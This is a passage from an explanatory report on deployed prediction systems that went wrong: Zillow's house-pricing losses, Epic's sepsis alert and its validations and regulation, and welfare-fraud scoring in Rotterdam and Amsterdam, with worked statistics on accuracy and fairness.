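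At the end of September 2021, Zillow owned 9,790 houses, which it valued at $3.76 billion, up from $491 million nine months earlier. Its borrowing under credit facilities had quadrupled to $2.67 billion.

The program ended within about two weeks. On October 17, Bloomberg reported that Zillow would stop making new purchases for the rest of the year. Zillow confirmed this the next day and blamed a backlog of renovations. On October 31, analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, reported that Zillow had listed many of its houses for less than it had paid. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Zillow wanted to sell about 7,000 houses to investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

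On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced the write-down and said it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put the workforce at roughly 8,000 and Michigan Public put it at more than 6,400, so the cut affected about 1,600 to 2,000 people.

Zillow also expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had already agreed to buy. This forecast was too pessimistic. Zillow (2022) told shareholders that houses had resold for more than expected and that the fourth-quarter write-down was $93 million. It put the total for the two quarters at $405 million, although the quarterly figures add up to $397 million. Including running costs and the costs of shutting down, the part of the company that bought and sold houses lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

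### What went wrong

Zillow's leaders blamed an extraordinary market that was hard to forecast. The pandemic had briefly frozen house sales, and prices had then risen at a record rate. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," Barton said on the November call, as Inman (2021) reported. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said the forecasts had failed to keep up when price growth accelerated. Growth then slowed sharply, and Zillow found it had agreed to pay more for houses than it could expect to resell them for. This is drift, because the likely resale price of the same house had changed.

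The explanation is true but incomplete. Parker said that prices were still rising, only more slowly. Zillow had told investors in August that price growth would "inevitably" slow, yet it did not lower its offers in time.

Shareholders who later sued Zillow put more of the blame on its managers. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised their complaint in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024). The shareholders allege that Zillow had fallen behind its rivals by early 2021 and started a programme called "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Zillow had previously based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of pricing analysts. Under the programme, managers allegedly added "overlays" that raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%. The shareholders say Zillow publicly credited the growth in purchases to better pricing models and strong demand.

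If the allegation is right, Zillow often paid more than its algorithm recommended, and better forecasts alone would not have prevented the losses. An extra 7% on a $350,000 house is $24,500, close to the average of $24,738 that Zillow lost, before interest, on each house it sold in the fourth quarter. But 7% was the alleged maximum, and the average increase may have been much smaller. Zillow's own statements support part of the allegation. Executives spoke of stronger offers in August, and Parker said in November that the company had decided to buy faster after its first-quarter results.

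The two explanations are compatible. In the spring the forecasts were too low, so managers had a good reason to raise offers. The increase probably took effect just as price growth slowed, so Zillow ended up overpaying. The jump in purchases may have been a warning, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is high for the current market.

Zillow gave only one reason for the pause in October, a shortage of renovation capacity. The shortage was real. Zillow bought more than three houses for every one it sold in the third quarter, and Parker admitted that the company had overestimated how quickly it could expand its operations. The shareholders allege that Zillow made the shortage worse by paying contractors less and giving them less work, so that many turned its jobs down. Zillow's renovation spending per house sold did fall, from $13,772 in the third quarter of 2020 to $7,369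 a year later, though this may be partly because it bought houses that needed less work.

Renovation delays made the forecasting problem worse because Zillow had to predict prices further ahead, and it also had to pay to hold the houses for longer. But delays cannot be the main cause of the further losses that Zillow predicted in November, because most of those losses were on houses it had not yet taken over.

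Opendoor, a rival house buyer, bought more houses than Zillow in the third quarter of 2021 and took no comparable write-down. This also suggests that the market alone did not cause Zillow's write-down. Zillow's own pricing decisions probably explain much of the difference.

### Why Zillow withdrew instead of repairing the system

Barton told investors that Zillow could have blamed exceptional events, adjusted its models and carried on, and he thought it could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. But he said it would be naive to assume that such events would not happen again. When the company included its recent errors in its financial plans, it found a high likelihood that the home-buying business would at some point endanger the whole company.

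The remaining error was too large for the amount of capital at risk. Barton said Zillow Offers could be consistently profitable only at a much larger scale, and spoke of a business 10 or 20 times its size at the time. At ten times the size, a write-down like the third quarter's would be about $3 billion, nearly as much as the $3.2 billion Zillow then held in cash and investments. A better model might have made such a loss less likely, but Zillow would have had to risk the company by relying on it.

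The usual fixes also conflicted with the need to grow. Lower offers would have reduced the risk on each house, but about 90% of serious sellers were already refusing Zillow's offers, and Barton said some were annoyed with the company. Buying only in places with predictable prices would have kept the business small. Going back to earlier pricing would have removed any overlays, but the earlier forecasts had also been wrong, in the opposite direction.

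When Zillow withdrew, it immediately stopped making new offers but still had to complete the purchases it had agreed to. It owned about 10,000 houses at the end of 2021 and expected to finish selling them in the second half of 2022. Zillow could leave the business because its websites and related services earned $545 million before tax in 2021, and homeowners could still sell in the ordinary way.

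Other buyers struggled when mortgage rates rose in 2022. Redfin, another property website, announced that November that it would close its house-buying business. Opendoor, which had no comparable core business to fall back on, continued to buy houses and reported a net loss of about $1.4 billion for the year. This supports Barton's view that the risk was inherent in the business, even if Zillow's decisions brought on its losses sooner.

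### The shareholders' lawsuit

Zillow's share price fell 32% over two days in November 2021, and shareholders sued, saying that the company's leaders had made Zillow Offers look better than it was and that investors had therefore paid too much for their shares. In August 2024 the district court allowed the case to proceed on behalf of people who bought shares between August 5 and November 2, 2021.

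Zillow appealed that decision and lost in September 2025. The outcome depended on whether Zillow had shown that the alleged misstatements did not affect its share price (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping*). The judges did not decide whether Zillow had misled anyone. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*).

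Just over three weeks later, Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million and expected insurance to cover about $48 million of that. Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters that the company did not admit wrongdoing and that the agreement still needed a judge's approval. If the judge approves it, there will be no trial to establish how much managers added to the algorithm's prices.

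## The Epic sepsis alert in American hospitals

Zillow found out how wrong its prices were when it resold the houses. A hospital that acts on a warning about a patient can't check the warning against the outcome in the same way, because treatment changes the outcome.

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection makes the organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to official figures cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes.

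Epic Systems sells software that many hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. The first version used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a risk. The software recalculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

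Researchers had built many sepsis models before Epic's, but hospitals had adopted few of them. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains that vendors of electronic health records filled this gap because they could put an alert inside software that clinicians already used. By 2021, Epic counted 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

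### The Michigan validation

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of the model. They compared its scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a case as sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code plus signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

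The hospital's threshold was a score of 6. The published totals imply these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of sepsis cases that the alert detects, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert, here 83%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, here 12%. Staff would therefore have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

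Unlike these three measures, the *area under the curve* (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Wong and Singh's team measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83.

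At the hospital's threshold, the model classified 80% of hospitalizations correctly, fewer than the 93% that software would have got right by never raising an alert. MedCity News (2021) reported the result as the model "only classifying patients correctly 63% of the time", which is a common misreading.

The model added little to what clinicians already did. It flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts to find each of these 183 patients.

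The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from how Epic defined sepsis. Singh said Epic had trained the model to predict cases that hospitals later billed as sepsis, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Billing practices differ between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases. Singh said the definition was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients, though Epic's analysis was not wrong.

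### Epic's reply

Epic answered that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration with a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. The company also said that hospitals need to tune the model before use and that customers can see its full formula. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the model would probably have caught the 183 patients, whom clinicians might have missed.

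The point about the 183 patients is fair, but the one about the threshold is weak, because the hospital chose 6 and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would then have missed more. Changing the threshold would not have changed the AUC.

Results varied at other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital therefore could not assume that another hospital's results would apply to its own patients.

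### COVID-19 and the hospital that switched the alert off

In April 2020, before the validation appeared, the Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported too many of them. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. They counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, with at most one per patient per day, and aligned the counts by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

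| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but not the 43% rise in the number of alerts. If only patients without alerts had left, the number would have stayed at 953 a day, or 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the increase must have come from new or sicker patients.

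In their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021) blamed drift. They argued that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many patients now had a fever from a virus. The alert counts fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy. Earlier work cited by Kamran and colleagues found that the model ranked patients by risk about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. The main problem may therefore have been that the threshold stayed the same while many patients' scores rose, so far more of them crossed it.

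Whatever the cause, staff noticed the fault before it appeared in any published statistics, and the hospital could act because a committee had the authority to switch the model off. The pause did not repair the model, and Michigan later turned the first version back on, using it for live alerts until it installed the second in late 2024.

### Whether the alert followed the doctors

An alert is useful only if it arrives before clinicians suspect sepsis. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score by ordering antibiotics.

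*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved that time earlier in steps. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they took as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

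| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance on predictions made before clinicians acted. Excluding later predictions matters because in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

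Some of the decline occurs because the record holds less data early in a stay, which makes any model less accurate. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If the shortage of data also lowered the Epic model's AUC by about 0.09, it explains more than half of that model's 0.15 drop, and the model's reliance on clinicians' orders explains the rest.

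### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. The new version replaced the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also changed the inputs and stopped defining sepsis by billing codes. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, doctors from several large organisations helped Epic choose Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function. Hospitals could also fit the model to data from their own past patients.

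Three independent evaluations appeared in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed the live model at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues did the same at three hospitals near Boston, but with the general version that Epic supplies before local fitting (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

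| Evaluation | Hospital visits | Fitted locally | AUC per visit | Alerts that were right, at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The second version outperformed the first at all four health systems and at every threshold. The first version, which ran in the background on the same patients, reached an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.84. At Mass General Brigham, the second version caught 82% of sepsis cases at a threshold that required staff to check about nine patients per true case. The first version had caught 33% at Michigan for about the same effort, though the two studies used different definitions and mixes of patients.

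The model also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues (2026) counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under the Sepsis-3 definition when they cut off the scores at the culture or antibiotic order. Their conclusion that the model did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition is too generous, because the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut off the scores at the first lactate order.

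Even a warning that comes a few hours before sepsis may be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians on when they would have started antibiotics in eight real cases. On average, they would have started seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset. However, clinicians reading a written case know that something is wrong and may treat sooner than they would on a busy ward.

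Most alerts are still false, largely because sepsis is rare. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, then

positive predictive value = sensitivity · p / [sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)].

In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, sepsis prevalence was 3.3%, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%, which means about 14.5% of alerts were correct. For half the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 98%.

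These figures are also based on one judgement per visit, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues instead evaluated the model each hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert fatigue, reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. The locally fitted model performed better at Mass General Brigham, with an AUC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon, but the two teams calculated the AUC differently.

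The right alert threshold still depends on local conditions. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour if a blood count is missing. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the evaluation, so the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of all cases.

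Many hospitals have not installed the improved version. Epic reported that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it and more than 100 still used the first. A review of Epic's prediction tools, described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, found that the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the underlying studies had tested first-generation models. That is true, but the finding is still a concern for hospitals using one.

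Better predictions do not guarantee better outcomes for patients, and the following studies do not establish that the second version saves lives. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that emergency patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when staff saw the first version's warnings, compared with 3.0 hours when they did not. A before-and-after study at another hospital found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, but Dutta and colleagues caution that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review of sepsis alerts of all kinds, linked them to a 19% lower risk of death.

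### Why retraining can make a medical model worse

Retraining on recent patients can backfire in medicine, because a useful alert changes the outcomes from which the next model learns.

Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain pattern of symptoms will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. An alert leads clinicians to treat 90% of them early, and early treatment prevents three-quarters of the bad outcomes. If r is the original risk, a the share treated and e the effectiveness of treatment, the records will show a risk of

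r · (1 − a · e) = 40% · (1 − 0.9 · 0.75) = 13%.

A model retrained on these records will treat the pattern as fairly low-risk. If the hospital sends alerts only above 20%, it will stop sending them for these patients, and their risk will rise back towards 40%. The retrained model correctly predicts what happens to patients who get the alert, but clinicians need to know what would happen without it.

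In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when hospitals retrain or build models after clinicians have acted on a model's predictions. They used 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and varied how often clinicians followed the model's advice and how well the treatment worked. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, with sensitivity held at 90%. A death model built after a kidney-injury model had been in use lost 8% to 15%. They found no updating method that worked in every case, and recommended that hospitals record when a model has influenced care.

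The size of these losses depends on the assumed treatment effects, and hospitals rarely know the true ones. An alert that clinicians ignore, or that comes after they have acted, changes few outcomes and so does little damage to the data.

Sepsis alerts can also create a distortion in the opposite direction, making the model look more accurate than it is. A patient counts as a Sepsis-3 case only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can turn a doubtful case into a recorded one. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which comes closest to testing this in live use, sepsis rates did not change significantly after the second version went live. That is reassuring, but the first version had already been sending alerts before the switch, so the comparison cannot show how either version affected the records relative to having no alert.

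Hospitals can avoid both distortions by training on data from before any alert was in use, but those data become more outdated every year and miss later changes such as COVID-19. Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would provide recent data free of these distortions, but those patients might miss out on a benefit. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham provides such data without taking alerts away from anyone, but only before the alert goes live.

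### What US rules require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, offer recommendations to a professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them instead of relying mainly on the software.

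Epic released its first model without FDA review. In guidance published in September 2022, the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions is not exempt from device regulation, and gave a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. In January 2026 it relaxed the policy for some tools that offer a single recommendation, but still classed urgent alerts as devices. The guidance is the agency's interpretation of the law and is not binding. Makers can get such tools authorised, as Prenosis did in April 2024 for Sepsis ImmunoScore, a machine-learning tool for sepsis.

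A maker normally needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed makers to seek approval for changes in advance by including a *predetermined change control plan* in a device's application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For a learned model, it specifies which data the maker will use, how it will retrain the model, and what results a new version must achieve before release. It also states whether updates will be the same at every site, which matters when a model is fitted to local conditions. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application.

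Such a plan prevents careless updates but does not solve the retraining problem by itself. If alerts have changed the outcomes in both the training and test data, a worse model can still pass the agreed test. The plan would have to require data on which patients received an alert and how clinicians responded.

After release, device makers must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. This reporting works well for visible faults, such as a broken pump. If the software misses a case of sepsis and the patient dies, the death looks like any other death from sepsis, so staff may never connect it with the software. The FDA can require further surveillance of particular devices, and in draft guidance of January 2025 it encouraged makers of devices that use machine learning to plan for monitoring their performance. The FDA has no general requirement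 to keep measuring a model's accuracy in use.

Health record software falls under a separate federal certification programme. Since January 2025, its rules have required vendors to tell customers how they developed and tested the prediction tools they supply, and to describe any plans for monitoring them. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these disclosure requirements. Even with the disclosures, a hospital still has to measure the alert's accuracy on its own patients, and smaller hospitals may not have the staff to do it.

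## Welfare-fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

A false alarm about sepsis takes up a few minutes of hospital staff's time, but a false alarm about welfare fraud can be much worse for the person concerned, because Dutch investigators may demand bank statements, summon people to interviews and visit them at home. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both used machine learning systems to help choose whom to investigate. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored people already on welfare. Amsterdam spent years building a fairer system for new applications, tried it on live cases in 2023 and then abandoned it.

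### Rotterdam's risk scores

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. With help from the consulting firm Accenture, the city built a model that gave each of them a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that they were breaking the rules. Officials ranked recipients by score and investigated those at the top, about 1,000 a year on average. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands for some of those investigated.

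The investigative reporters Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the model in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. Like Epic's second sepsis model, it used gradient-boosted trees. It had 500 trees, and each applied up to nine tests to a person's data. The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' opinions, some of them about a person's appearance.

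The city retrained the model every year on people it had already investigated, who were not a representative sample. It had picked some at random and others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the training cases involved a violation, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, where a representative sample of that size would have had about 880, yet age affected the scores more than any other input.

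According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. If random checks find violations in 21 of 100 cases, the model would probably find them in about 32, so roughly two-thirds of the investigations would have found nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's accuracy curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". That is harsher than the city's figure supports, but the improvement was small for a system that used so much personal information.

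### The audit and the reporters' tests

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the model in April 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), found that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and that recipients could not tell what part the algorithm had played in their selection. The auditors warned that an input for low literacy could stand in for other characteristics and bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. They also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods. The city accepted all six recommendations. Within days, the trade union FNV (2021) and a civil-rights group asked the city council to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether the city could do so lawfully.

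Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021. The city later told the reporters that its own assessments had also found bias, and that it had changed the selection of inputs four times without being able to remove the bias. The model's code included a script for checking whether any gender, age group or district was over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

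The reporters obtained the model through a public records request. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally included them in the code of a web page of charts. With the model and the data, the reporters could compare the scores of real groups, such as parents and non-parents. They also made copies of the data in which they changed only one characteristic for everybody, to see how much it affected the score by itself. They counted a score as high if it was in the top 10% of scores for the training data.

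With everything else unchanged, the model gave high scores about 2.2 times as often to people with poor Dutch as to people with good Dutch, and 1.25 times as often to women as to men. Parents were over-represented among the high scores by a factor of almost 1.7, but the factor was only 1.09 when the reporters made everyone a parent of one child, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. Small effects also added up. The model produced high scores more than five times as often when the reporters gave everyone the characteristics of a migrant mother as when they gave everyone the characteristics of a single Dutch man.

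These tests show which characteristics raised the scores, but not whether the scores were wrong, because the reporters did not know which people had broken the rules. Some of the altered records may also have described unlikely people, such as a 60-year-old with a small child. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and agreed that language was an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified the biases before it used the model, by examining the categories it was built on. They date the end of the model to 2023 and credit the reporters, but Rotterdam had by then not used it for almost two years. The city was already working on a replacement. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) covers the pilot phase of a new algorithm for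 selecting recipients for re-examination.

### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. That year the public learned that the national tax authorities had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to send fewer applicants to investigators and find errors in a larger share of those it sent. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

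The city gave reporters several versions of the model and ran tests for them on data it could not legally release. The reporters published the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the latter with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

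Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

logit(P) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅).

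P is the estimated probability that an application deserves investigation, and each f is one of the curves. Some versions of the method add terms for pairs of inputs. Staff can see how much each input added to an applicant's score, which was hard to do with Rotterdam's 500 trees.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

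### Four ways to count wrongful flags

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

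These comparisons depend on what one divides by. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model illustrate this:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

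The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, because the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If the model wrongly flags 137 of a group's 1,000 applicants, the share is 13.7%.

The measures are linked, because

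wrongly flagged share = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong.

For Dutch applicants, the wrongly flagged share is 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%. If a model flags one group more often than another, it cannot equalise both the wrongly flagged share and the reliability of its flags across the groups. When the city later reduced the gap in wrongly flagged shares, the gap in reliability grew. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in stating that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. But in general, no imperfect model can close all the gaps when groups differ in how often their applications contain errors.

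### The correction

The developers then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others when they refitted the model. Suppose the data contained 100 applications from each group, and 60 of the non-Western and 40 of the Western applications deserved investigation. The developers could count each of those 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of those 40 as 1.25 cases. Among the applications that were in order, they would count each of the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 Western ones as 0.83. Each group would then have the equivalent of 50 cases of each kind, so the model would be less likely to treat inputs associated with nationality as signs of error. Amsterdam's developers raised and lowered the weights in the same directions as in this example.

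In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and it appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, full-time parents had already been flagged more often than others, and the reweighting widened that gap, which the city had not tested for.

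A correction fitted to past applicants may not suit new ones. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and the model relies on two signs, earlier benefits and several addresses. Nobody has both signs, and the model flags no blameless applicant who has neither. Among blameless applicants, the first model flags 20% of those with earlier benefits and 40% of those with several addresses. The corrected model flags 40% of those with earlier benefits and 20% of those with several addresses.

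| Applicants | Blameless, with earlier benefits | Blameless, with several addresses | Wrongly flagged by first model | Wrongly flagged by corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, group A | 200 | 100 | 8% | 10% |
| Old, group B | 100 | 300 | 14% | 10% |
| New, group A | 300 | 100 | 10% | 14% |
| New, group B | 100 | 200 | 10% | 8% |

The correction completely removes the bias among the old applicants. The new applicants differ only slightly: group A has 100 more people who have had benefits before, and group B has 100 fewer people with several addresses. The first model would have been fair on the new applicants, but the corrected model is biased against group A.

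### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports reports that the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives the dates as April to July.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also failed in its main purpose. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be correct as theirs.

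The model flagged too many people, probably because it overstated their risk. More than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The same error arose in the earlier example of a disease that becomes rarer. If the share of people who deserved investigation fell from 50% to 7% and nothing else changed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have solved this problem by raising the threshold.

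The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The mix of applicants may have changed, as in the example above, and chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in seven even if the model treated men and women alike. If it had wrongly flagged 240 of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same ratio. The labels are also in doubt, because the city admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation was partly subjective.

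The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the system did not discriminate. His team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs for the city, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that had shown "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

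Amsterdam found the fault within months of going live, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years before suspending it. Amsterdam could act quickly because it had decided beforehand what to measure and had checked the results by group. But it never repaired the system and went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate.

### Tested models and unexamined caseworkers

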